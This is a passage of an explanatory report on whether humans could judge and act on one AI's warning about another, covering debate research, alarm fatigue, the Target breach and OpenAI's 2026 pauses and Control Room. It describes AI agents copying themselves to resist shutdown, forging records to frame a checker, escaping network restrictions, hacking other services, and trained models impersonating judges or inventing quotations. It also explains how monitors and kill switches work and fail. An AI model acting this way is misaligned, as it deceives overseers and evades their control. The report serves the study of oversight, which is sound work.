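| 10 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.67 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.52 | 0.07 |

With equal weights, an agent can hide false accusations among true ones and keep a fair reputation. Rising penalties prevent this. The system that used them came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations, though no system was best in all 12.

Such penalties could ruin an honest checker's reputation where misconduct is rare. In the earlier example of a million tasks, 76 true warnings and 100 false ones remained after a moderate review. This formula would give a checker with that record a reputation of about 0.005, and the company would ignore it even though 43% of its warnings were right. The shipping company could instead penalize only statements that its records disprove, such as a claim that the agent rented a server when the supplier has no record of the rental. A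 mistaken suspicion about why the agent rented a real server would then carry no penalty.

None of these penalties applies to a checker that stays silent. Rewards can even encourage delay. If a checker gets a larger reward for exposing a serious attack than for reporting a small breach, it has a reason to let the breach grow. The company could give the same reward for both, and could mix staged incidents with real work to measure how many of those incidents the checker fails to report.

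## Whether humans could judge the warning

Even if the checker reports every incident, the reader still has to decide whether each report is true. Suppose the shipping company's checker tells the engineer that the agent has copied its files to rented servers to survive a shutdown. A minute later the agent writes that the checker is the rogue AI, and that it rented the servers and forged the records. The agent asks the engineer to suspend the checker at once. The engineer could receive the same two messages whichever AI was rogue.

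### Two accusations in the same words

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which an accusation should change the engineer's mind:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the accusation is true / chance if it is false)

If honest and rogue systems make accusations equally often, an engineer who thought the accuser was 50% likely to be honest has no reason to change that estimate. A more eloquent message doesn't help, because an equally capable rogue AI can write just as well. The conflicting claims do show that at least one of the AIs is lying or mistaken, which is a good reason to investigate.

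Suppose the engineer asks the supplier who ordered the servers. Suppose also that true accusations pass this check 90% of the time and false ones pass 20% of the time, perhaps because a rogue AI can sometimes plant evidence. If half of 100 accusations are true, 45 true ones and 10 false ones will pass. An accusation that passes is therefore 82% likely to be true, and one that fails is still 11% likely to be true.

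| True accusations that survive | False accusations that survive | Chance that a surviving accusation is true |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 60% |
| 90% | 20% | 82% |
| 100% | 20% | 83% |
| 90% | 2% | 98% |

The company gains much more by making the check harder to fool than by making sure every true accusation passes. A second, independent check of the same quality would raise the share of passing accusations that are true from 82% to 95%. If misconduct is so rare that only 1% of a checker's alarms are right, about 4% of the alarms that pass one such check are right.

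*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a procedure based on this principle. A person accepts an AI's claim only if it passes a series of checks, each with a limited chance of passing a false claim. The AI's answers can influence which question the person asks next, so the limit has to hold after every possible conversation. With a limit of 20% per check, fewer than 1% of false claims would pass three checks. If true claims pass each check 90% of the time, about 73% would pass all three, so a failed check would not prove that the agent is innocent.

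At the shipping company, the engineer uses the checker's report to decide where to look. A rogue checker could point to records it had forged, so the engineer should choose at least some of the checks without its advice.

### What rival informants reveal

Economists have studied decisions that depend on advice from people with a stake in the outcome. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) assumes that informants can withhold facts but can't lie, because the decision-maker can verify whatever they present.

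Under that assumption, even a single informant may reveal everything. If the agent's server bills were harmless, it would show them, so the engineer can treat a missing bill as the worst possible one. An agent with any other bill then does better by showing it. But the engineer has to know the agent's goals and which records it holds.

Rivalry between the AIs helps an engineer who can't reason this way and believes whatever the AIs prove. The engineer will still decide correctly if, for every wrong decision the engineer might make, at least one AI prefers the right one and has the evidence to persuade the engineer to make it. The agent shows the records that favour it, and the checker shows the rest. This fails if both AIs want to hide the same record, if neither has the decisive record, or if the engineer can't tell a real record from a forged one.

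In *A Model of Expertise* (2001), Vijay Krishna and John Morgan study advice that no one can verify. Two fully informed experts advise a decision-maker in turn, and each prefers a decision somewhat different from the one that is best for the decision-maker. Consulting the second expert never helps if both are biased in the same direction, but it always helps if they are biased in opposite directions, because each then has a reason to contradict the other's exaggerations. Even then, one round of advice leaves some information hidden, but giving the experts a chance to reply can reveal all of it.

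These experts care about the facts as well as their own preferences. An expert who wants the same decision whatever the facts are has no reason to reveal anything. A rogue AI facing a shutdown may be such an expert, since it wants to keep running whether or not it rented the servers. Milgrom and Roberts's conditions are more useful here because the company can help meet them by keeping records that neither AI can alter.

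### A debate before a judge

In AI debate, two AIs argue in front of a judge who knows or understands less than they do. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it mainly as a way to train AIs on tasks too complicated for people to assess. Both AIs receive a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements. A person decides which AI said the most useful true things, and that AI wins while the other loses.

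The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In the paper's example, one AI recommends Alaska for a holiday and the other recommends Bali. The first replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The traveller doesn't have to compare every feature of the two places, because each AI picks the objection it expects to be decisive.

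Irving and colleagues also prove that, in an idealised debate between perfect players, a judge can settle any question that a computer could answer with a moderate amount of memory, even if the computation would take an extremely long time. Computer scientists call this class of questions PSPACE. By comparison, a judge working alone can settle only questions that are quick to work out, and a judge who checks one AI's answer can also settle questions that are hard to solve but easy to check, like a sudoku.

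Counting prime numbers shows how this works:

1. An AI lies about how many primes there are below one million.
2. It must also say how many there are in each half of the range. The two counts have to add up, so at least one is wrong.
3. Its rival names a half with a wrong count, and the AI must divide that half in the same way.
4. After about 20 divisions only one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

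The judge only has to do some addition and check one number for the liar to lose. Similarly, an engineer could trace a dispute about a million log entries to the one entry on which the two AIs disagree.

To judge the warning, humans need the dispute to end in evidence they can check. Irving and colleagues point out that two AIs can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody reveals the coin. Likewise, if the dispute between the checker and the agent comes down to a record that either could have forged, further debate won't settle it.

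In MIT Technology Review's *How can we be sure AI will behave?*, the computer scientist Ariel Procaccia raised the concern that AIs may already need a solid grasp of human values to debate questions of value in terms a person understands. That grasp is part of what the training is supposed to produce. This is less of a problem when the AIs debate who rented a server than when they debate whether the rental was harmful.

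### Prosecuting malicious statements

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the debate proposal, had earlier described a scheme in which AIs accuse one another before a human judge. In Arbital's *Handling errors with arguments*, one AI proposes an action for a robot and a second may challenge it. If it does, they argue in front of a person, and the winner gains a point while the loser loses one. If there is no challenge, the proposer gains a point and the second AI gets nothing, so the second AI has reason to challenge only if it expects to win.

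A persuasive AI might manipulate the person during the argument, so Christiano adds watchdog AIs. One watchdog can claim that a statement is malicious, and another can defend it. If the person agrees with the claim, the AI that made the statement loses the original argument. Other watchdogs check these watchdogs in turn, down to AIs simple enough for a person to judge unaided.

Christiano shows that the number of bad actions and the number of disputes a person must settle both stay within a multiple of R, the most by which the AIs' total score can fall short of what the intended behaviour would earn. To catch more bad actions, he gives the challenger about R opportunities to object to each action. If R is 20, as few as 5% of the challenger's possible responses might be sensible. Twenty independent attempts would then have a 64% chance of including a sensible one.

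The scheme does not solve the problem of identical accusations, because it assumes that an accuser can convince the person of any real malice and that a defender can clear any innocent statement. The watchdogs must also be safer than the AIs they watch, perhaps because they are less capable or can send only very short messages. A company that wanted a checker of equal capability could restrict the length of its messages but not its capability.

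### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

A dishonest AI can sometimes defend a false conclusion with an argument so complicated that its honest rival can't find the error, a problem known as obfuscated arguments. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) describes early experiments in which people debated simple but counterintuitive physics questions. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) reports that the problem arose naturally in that research.

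Suppose the agent defends its file copy with 1,000 technical claims about the company's software. The copy is safe only if all of them are true, and one is false. The checker is sure that the copy is unsafe but can't identify the false claim, and if it challenges one at random, it has a 0.1% chance of picking the false one. The agent may not be able to identify it either. The engineer sees the checker make an accusation without evidence.

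The 2018 proof unrealistically assumes that the honest AI can do an enormous amount of computing. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removes this assumption with debates that an honest AI can win using a manageable amount of computing, even if the liar uses vastly more. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that people could judge, which might be impractical for a large program.

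The 2025 method keeps the short debate but changes the challenger's job. One AI, the prover, divides its argument into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, gives each claim a probability of being true. The prover must then pick one probability and argue that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

The checker, as estimator, could give each of the agent's 1,000 claims a 99.9% probability of being true. If errors are independent, the chance that all the claims are true is about 37%, so the argument fails. The agent can't win by pointing to an unreasonable estimate, because it can't locate the flaw.

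The same estimates would lead the checker to reject an honest agent's argument even if all 1,000 of its claims were true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the agent's argument to be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its claims don't overturn the conclusion. Suppose the agent instead offers five independent pieces of evidence, any three of which would be enough. If the checker gives each a 90% chance of being sound, the chance that at least three are sound is about 99%.

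With a stable argument, an honest prover can win against any dishonest estimator. An honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, whether or not the argument is stable, without using much more computing power than its opponent. In theory, a rogue checker couldn't condemn an honest agent that had a stable defence, and a rogue agent couldn't reliably get past an honest checker. The paper's main theorem originally contained an error, which a July 2026 revision corrected by changing the definition of stability.

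The company has to decide whether the agent must prove that the copy is safe or the checker must prove that the agent is dangerous. The first rule sometimes blocks harmless work, and the second sometimes rejects true warnings. Missing a rogue AI could do far more harm than delaying a backup, so it makes sense to put the burden of proof on the agent, at least for actions that the checker has flagged.

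### When the judge can't see the evidence

Most early experiments used questions about texts that the judge was not shown. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two AIs read a science fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge saw only the debate, but software marked which quotations really came from the story.

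Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they saw only the question. With a single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half the time, they scored 78%. AI judges scored 76% after a debate, 54% with one adviser and 48% with only the question. More persuasive debaters made the AI judges more accurate, whereas more persuasive advisers made them less accurate, which suggests that persuasive skill may help judges find the right answer when an opponent can reply.

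Khan and colleagues say that these results depend on the verified quotations, because without them a dishonest debater could invent a different story that supported its answer. The researchers also used models trained to be honest, which may be worse at lying than a rogue AI.

Later that year, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested AI judges on nine tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Debate again helped most judges when the text was hidden from them, but they did even better when they could read it. If the engineer has time, reading the relevant records is probably better than reading two AIs' arguments about them.

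### When the judge can't follow the question

Debate gave weaker judges little or no advantage over answering alone on the tasks with no hidden text, such as mathematics and logic, but it was more useful for catching a stronger AI's mistakes. When a single adviser chose its own answer, judges were equally convinced whether that answer was right or wrong. They were much better at rejecting wrong answers when a second AI argued against those answers.

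In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when a critic helps a judge. The judges saw a stronger AI's answer along with the whole problem, which was either a programming task or an abstract puzzle. Adding a critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of stronger AI and judge, and made no difference in the other two. The score gave equal weight to spotting right and wrong answers.

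The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims. In the two pairings where the critic didn't help, judges checked much less after hearing from it and took its objection on trust. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that an engineer who reads only the checker's summary may not benefit from it. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so one clear objection may be as useful as a long debate.

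Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, collected 507 human judgments about unfamiliar technologies, such as mirror life. They arranged for about half the participants to start with a false belief about the general topic. The debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and had no verified quotations to show. The table compares these results with the earlier ones.

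| Study | Judge | Help | Accuracy without help | Accuracy with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | People | Debate | 60% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | People | One adviser | 60% | 78% |
| Carro and colleagues | People | Debate | 41% | 58% |
| Carro and colleagues | People | One adviser | 51% | 49% |
| Carro and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | Debate | 85% | 90% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85% | 79% |

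Debate corrected many people's mistakes, but 58% is not much better than tossing a coin. Khan and colleagues had also trained and selected their judges, so the missing quotations may explain only part of the gap. The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance.

Combining several people's judgments in a vote that gave more weight to confident members raised accuracy from 46% to 65%. Discussing the debate afterwards did not raise it further. People who were at least 85% confident were right 75% of the time, but they gave only 28% of the answers. An engineer with an urgent warning may not be able to ignore the other 72%.

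### Winning without being right

Two AIs that compete to convince a person may learn to exploit the person's weaknesses. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues had 369 people read debates about detective stories, in which one AI accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect (*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, 2026). In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as jargon, extra length, a logical fallacy or repeated emphasis on an early impression.

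On average, the tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them. Only 30% of participants correctly identified which side had used one. The researchers had kept only debates in which the trick changed at least one AI judge's verdict, so a typical trick might have less effect. But none of the tricks was tailored to the reader, and a rogue AI that had worked with the engineer for months could tailor its tricks to them.

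People were right 63% of the time when the truthful AI, the one accusing the culprit, spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. This suggests that a rogue AI could gain by making the first accusation. But the study used only four stories, and the speaking order never changed within a story, so the two stories in which the truthful AI spoke first may have been easier to judge.

Participants who explained their verdict by citing physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Perhaps more careful readers both notice physical evidence and reach better verdicts, so telling everyone to look for it might improve accuracy by less than this difference. Giving an engineer that instruction would still take little effort.

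Training can make the problem better or worse. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained an AI on mathematics problems by rewarding it whenever a weaker AI judge accepted its answer. Without a critic, the AI learned to fool the judge, often by adding comments that impersonated the judge. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer. The AI's best accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly.

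The critic's behaviour is less encouraging for anyone who wants to train a checker this way. In early trials it won nearly every debate by writing at great length, until the researchers limited its word count. Against an especially weak judge, it invented quotations and falsely claimed that the other AI had misread the problem. Some critics were told to confirm correct solutions, but they were rewarded for winning and learned to attack those solutions anyway.

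In a separate test, the researchers rewarded a critic only for convincing the judge of the truth. The critic improved slowly, although another version had learned to recognise correct answers well. A checker can therefore detect that the agent is dangerous and still be bad at persuading anyone.

Many debate experiments assign one AI a false answer to defend, which may not resemble real deception. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) points out that lying means defending something one believes to be false. It used questions with no known answer and found that AIs argue more persuasively for what they believe. That would favour an honest checker over a lying agent, but it would also make a sincerely mistaken checker more convincing.

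### What kind of question a warning raises

A single warning usually contains several claims, and the experiments apply to them differently.

| Claim in the warning | What the engineer can do | Closest experiment |
|---|---|---|
| The scheduling software has a flaw | Try the attack on a test copy | Programming tasks with a critic |
| The agent rented servers and copied its files | Look up the order and the login records | Hidden stories with verified quotations |
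| The copied program would restart itself after a shutdown | Run it on an isolated machine, or ask an expert to read it | Programming tasks with a critic |
| The agent wants to escape human control | Weigh the two AIs' explanations | Debates on questions with no known answer, which can't show whether the judge was right |

Debate has worked best on questions about a text the judge can't see. Claims about what happened are most like these questions, provided that neither AI can change the logs. A warning about a complicated program is more like a question the judge can't follow, where debate helps less reliably. The engineer judging it needs a critic that can point to something testable, such as a command that makes the program misbehave.

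The agent's purpose remains hidden, but the engineer may not need to determine it. If the agent copied its own files to servers that no task required, the company can suspend the agent's access whatever the motive was. A warning can therefore rest on weaker evidence about purpose when the proposed response is limited and reversible than when it is to delete the agent.

The company could also ask the two AIs to identify together the points on which they disagree. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has AIs reduce a dispute to simpler points that the judge can verify, and reports that judges' accuracy improved by an average of 12.9%. This would suit an engineer who has ten minutes and access to the supplier's bill. It also gives the checker and the agent a reason to communicate, which Drexler would rather avoid, so the engineer should relay their messages and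 keep a copy.

Whatever the format, the engineer should make both AIs give their full accounts before opening any more records. Irving and colleagues tested a similar rule in a game where an AI judge had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels, which an honest AI and a liar took turns choosing. The honest AI won 74% of the games when the liar could change its answer during the game, and 89% when the liar had to name its false digit at the start. In the shipping company example, the agent would have to say when the checker rented the servers, from which account and how it paid. The engineer could then compare each detail with the supplier's records.

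## Whether anyone would act in time

Even when people believe a warning, someone with the authority to stop the agent has to hear about it and act while stopping still helps. At three in the morning, the shipping company's engineer may be sure that the agent has copied itself but lack permission to halt a system that books every container. Hospitals and corporate security teams have faced the same problem for years, and their records show how often people fail to act on an alarm.

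### Alarms in hospitals

Intensive care monitors sound an alarm when a patient's heart rhythm, breathing or blood pressure leaves a set range. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew et al., 2014) reports on five intensive care units at a San Francisco hospital. In 31 days the monitors produced more than 2.5 million alarms for 461 patients. Audible alarms went off 187 times per bed per day, about once every eight minutes. The researchers checked 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms and found that 89% were false.

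Hospital staff who hear too many alarms start to ignore them, turn them down or switch them off, which is known as alarm fatigue. In 2013 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, said it had received reports of 98 alarm-related incidents over three and a half years, and that 80 of them ended in death. Hospitals reported these incidents voluntarily, so the true number was probably higher.

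Better alarm settings can remove most of the noise. Whalen and colleagues described in 2014 how a heart unit at Boston Medical Center cut its audible alarms from 87,823 a week to 9,967. The unit silenced alarms that nobody needed to act on and reclassified the important ones as urgent, which meant a nurse had to answer them.

An AI company can handle far fewer false alarms than a hospital can. A nurse can often check an alarm by glancing at the patient, while an engineer may need ten minutes to read an agent's records. At that rate, checking 187 warnings a day would take 31 hours.

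### The Target breach

In November 2013, hackers planted programs on the tills of the US retailer Target to copy customers' card details. Target had recently bought a $1.6 million detection tool from the security company FireEye. Bloomberg Businessweek's 2014 article *Missed Alarms and 40 Million Stolen Credit Card Numbers* reports that the tool raised an alert on 30 November, as the hackers installed software to send the data out. Target's monitoring team in Bangalore passed the alert to the company's security centre in Minneapolis, which did not act on it. More alerts followed on 2 December, the day the hackers began sending the data out.

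Target confirmed the theft only after the US Justice Department contacted it on 12 December. By then the hackers had 40 million card numbers, and they also took personal details of up to 70 million people.

Target later said its staff had evaluated the activity and decided it did not need immediate follow-up. The company logged a huge number of security events every week, so the alert may have looked like many others. The people who noticed the problem were also not the people who could fix it. The FireEye tool could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's staff had switched that function off. Security teams often do this so that a person makes the final decision.

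The detection tool detected the danger and reported it before any data left, but the warning still failed. A more capable detector would have made little difference. A checker that explained what the software was for might have done somewhat better, because a plain explanation is harder to mistake for routine noise than a generic alert.

### How sure people need to be

Stopping a system costs money even when the warning is false. Let p be the probability that the warning is true, C the cost of stopping an honest agent, and H the harm that stopping a rogue one would prevent. Stopping is worthwhile when:

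p > C / (C + H)

Suppose that suspending the shipping company's agent for a night costs $20,000 and that stopping a real escape would prevent $2 million of harm. The engineer should then suspend the agent if the warning has more than about a 1% chance of being true, rather than wait to be certain.

Delay raises the level of suspicion needed to justify stopping. If 90% of the harm happens in the first hour, an engineer who spends that hour investigating can prevent only $200,000 of it, so stopping is worthwhile only if the suspicion is above about 9%. For an engineer who began with a 5% suspicion and learned nothing in the hour, stopping would have been worthwhile at the start but no longer is.

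The engineer may also have different incentives from the company. If a manager would be as angry about a needless shutdown as about a missed attack, the engineer has a personal reason to wait until the warning is at least 50% likely to be true. The company can fix this by promising not to punish anyone who suspends the agent in good faith.

However, a threshold of 1% can mean 99 needless suspensions for every real one. By the time a real one came, the staff would probably have stopped trusting the checker, as nurses stop trusting monitors that give too many false alarms. A cheaper way to stop the agent would help more. If the engineer could block only its new server orders, at a cost of $500 a night, 99 mistakes would cost about $50,000 instead of almost $2 million.

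### Stopping a model at OpenAI

Since August 2026, OpenAI has had a procedure that avoids several of Target's mistakes. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything worrying to increasingly capable AI investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. Unless the teams can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

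| | Target in 2013 | OpenAI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives an urgent alert | A team in Bangalore, which informs Minneapolis | Safety, security and research teams |
| What happens if they remain unsure | The alert gets no immediate follow-up | The teams are expected to pause the activity |
| Automatic response | Available but switched off | Monitors can pause a job themselves |

The automatic response in the last row came with a system that OpenAI announced in November. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system tracks research jobs and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains the steps:

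1. A monitoring model reads the reasoning and actions of the model in training. Depending on the risk, it raises an alarm or pauses the job directly.
2. To stop a job, the monitor sends the job's identification number to Control Room.
3. The next time the job asks for more output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
4. If Control Room has marked the job as stopped, the software refuses the request.

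The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the permission check uses cached information, and OpenAI wants to eliminate the delay. If Control Room fails or is tampered with, the software refuses every request until Control Room is working again. A rogue AI that disabled Control Room would therefore stop itself, but an ordinary fault would also interrupt legitimate research.

People are still the slowest part of the process. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting something, and the teams may then take another 30 minutes to decide. With the 35 seconds added, a model could keep working for about an hour after the first sign of trouble. That is much shorter than the eight days that passed in July between the start of the Hugging Face break-in and the alert that exposed the agents, but longer than the 27 minutes it took fake proofs to spread to all the remaining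 problems in the DeepMind experiment. For the most serious breaches, it makes sense to let the monitor stop the job and have people review the decision afterwards.

Control Room works by blocking the model from running on OpenAI's research computers. It can't recall a message the model has already sent, or stop a copy that is running on somebody else's servers. It covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, and the company has separate arrangements for the models it offers to the public.

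### Who can stop a whole project

An engineer may be able to pause one job, but executives decide whether to halt the development of a model. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees these decisions. The leaders who can reject the group's recommendations are also responsible for the company's products and revenue.

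Many AI companies have promised to halt development under certain conditions. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists commitments to do so if a dangerous capability appears before the company has adequate safeguards. These promises make responsibility clearer, because the company has decided in advance what should trigger a halt. But the company usually also judges whether the trigger has occurred.

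Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (2026) shows how much room that leaves. OpenAI's policy promised to "halt further development" of a model with critical hacking ability until the company had specified strong enough safeguards. One sign of that ability was a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, carried out without human guidance. Some experts thought in July that the agents behind the Hugging Face attack might already qualify. On 7 August, OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about Astra, a model it said had no part in the attack.

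Competition makes stopping harder, since a company that pauses alone may lose ground to its rivals. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Altman discussed a voluntary pause with other leading companies in September, but that agreement could be hard to reach. Anthropic had said a month earlier that it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

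Even monitoring takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI estimates that its monitors use about 20% as much as the work they cover. It says it won't bill customers for this, but in September it was so short of computing power that it temporarily closed its $200 subscription to new customers. A company in such a shortage may be tempted to monitor less.

### The pauses of August and September

OpenAI stopped work several times in 2026, for different reasons and to different extents. Right after the Hugging Face incident, it stopped running its most advanced models in research jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. Some jobs soon resumed under tighter controls, while others had to wait for changes.

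OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. During that time it strengthened its test environments and extended its monitoring, including to types of work it had not monitored in July. When it announced this on 18 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold. The changes had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

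Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the first time the company had paused parts of its development over safety. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", and also cited Astra's abilities. If so, the pause was partly a response to a danger that had not yet caused harm. But by then the July agents had hacked Hugging Face and four other services, so it is hard to know what OpenAI would have done about Astra alone.

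The new safeguards failed within five weeks. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot service. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). It would resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and testing the system further. In *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, Kahn (2026) notes that the upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient.

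That pause ended on 1 October. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the resulting rules for models in research, in use by staff and in public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) reports that models are now trained without an internet connection, and that a job stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. The response to this kind of breach therefore doesn't depend on an employee deciding to act.

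OpenAI also held back a new model in late September because it fell short in safety tests. The concerns included whether it stayed within the limits of its task and accurately told users what it had done. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision but said that such choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary process. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, found it peculiar that people debated the decision, since nobody would ask whether to sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail.

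### Once the AI has spread

A company can pause its own computers, but if a rogue AI escaped to machines around the world, governments would have to respond. RAND found in July 2025 that governments and developers had no shared way of analysing a loss of control, and did not agree on which abilities could lead to one or which warning signs were best. Companies' safety policies also differed on when to escalate a problem. A government official who received a checker's warning might therefore have no rule for deciding whether it was an emergency.

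RAND recommends that developers write clear procedures for escalating a warning and practise them regularly. It wants governments to consider mandatory incident reports, protect employees who raise concerns and track large amounts of computing power. It also asks developers to prepare containment measures that are quick to use and adaptable to the incident. It says ordinary security tools such as firewalls are still necessary but may not be enough.

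In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise later that year, participants played senior US national security officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They found they badly needed to know who or what was behind the attack, because the answer would shape how they dealt with other countries. A checker that had followed the agents from the start could help show that no foreign government had sent them. Other countries might not believe an American company's AI, though, so the underlying records would matter more than its conclusions.

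Vermeer considered three last resorts: AI tools that fight another AI, a global internet shutdown and nuclear detonations. All three are much worse than a pause, though the United States could in theory use any of them on its own and at short notice. Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI* (2025) summarises the conclusion that none of them is reliable. The side effects could include nuclear retaliation and economic devastation, and a complete internet shutdown may be nearly impossible because the network is so decentralised.

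Vermeer's analysis is preliminary and leaves out more local measures, such as cutting the power to one data centre, so it does not show that people would be helpless against every escaped AI. But it does give a strong reason to value early warnings, because stopping a job on one company's computers is far less drastic than any of the three measures it examines.

### Duties to report

People outside a company may need a warning raised inside it, as Hugging Face would have in July. California's SB 53, a state law on advanced AI, took effect on 1 January 2026. According to TensorFeed, it covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI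 and Anthropic have signed, sets deadlines for these reports.

| Rule | Incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| SB 53 | Any other critical safety incident | 15 days |
| EU code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying itself out | 5 days |
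| EU code | Death of a person | 10 days |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, basic rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The definitions leave large gaps. Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the Hugging Face attack caused neither. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. The agents in July were taking a test, though not one meant to provoke deception, so lawyers could argue either way about whether that exclusion applies.

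The AI Act has a broader exemption for research, testing and development of a model before its release, though testing in real-world conditions is not exempt. A company could argue that the exemption covers an unreleased model that escapes from a test. Regulators could answer that a model breaking into another company's computers is no longer confined to research. This dispute matters because the most capable models are often unreleased.

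These deadlines also start only when a company learns of the incident. OpenAI staff connected the attack with their own agents nine days after it began, so even under a 24-hour deadline they would have reported it on the tenth day. A good checker would make the deadline start sooner, which helps the public but gives a reluctant company a reason not to buy one. Inspectors could reduce this temptation by penalising companies that fail to look for incidents.

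Under SB 53, most reports go to California's emergency services office, which must also accept reports from the public. The law protects certain employees who report serious dangers, mainly those whose job is to manage such dangers. That could help a safety engineer at an AI developer who believed a checker when management did not. It would not protect the shipping company's engineer, because the law covers developers and not their customers.

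Some disclosure goes beyond the law. In September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out a voluntary process for publishing cases of misalignment, along with six reports on behaviour from the previous six months. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company follows the two laws, says that its safety policy does not depend on the laws' computing-power thresholds. OpenAI can therefore act on a danger in a smaller model, but nobody outside the company can make it do so.

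### Two readings of 2026

An optimist can point out that people did act. OpenAI interrupted valuable work, kept its largest training run on hold and built a faster way to stop its models. In September it paused its most capable models because an agent had reached a chatbot, a much smaller incident than July's. Lawmakers responded too. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) describes growing efforts in the US Congress to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill. OpenAI also supported international standards for deciding when development should slow or stop, in a September statement.

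A pessimist can reply that the biggest changes came after agents had attacked five services. OpenAI chose what to pause and when to start again, and its rivals did not have to join in. The September escape also showed that a company can stop, make expensive improvements and restart with an important gap still open.

The pessimist's account fits July and August better, but September gives the optimist some support, because OpenAI reacted to a breach while it was still small. In both cases, though, the company was responding to something an agent had already done. An AI's warning that another system is planning an attack would be a harder test, because executives would have to accept the downsides of stopping without a victim or a breach to justify it. The decision on Astra comes closest to that test, since it rested on evidence of what the model could do, but OpenAI made it less than a month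 after learning that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.
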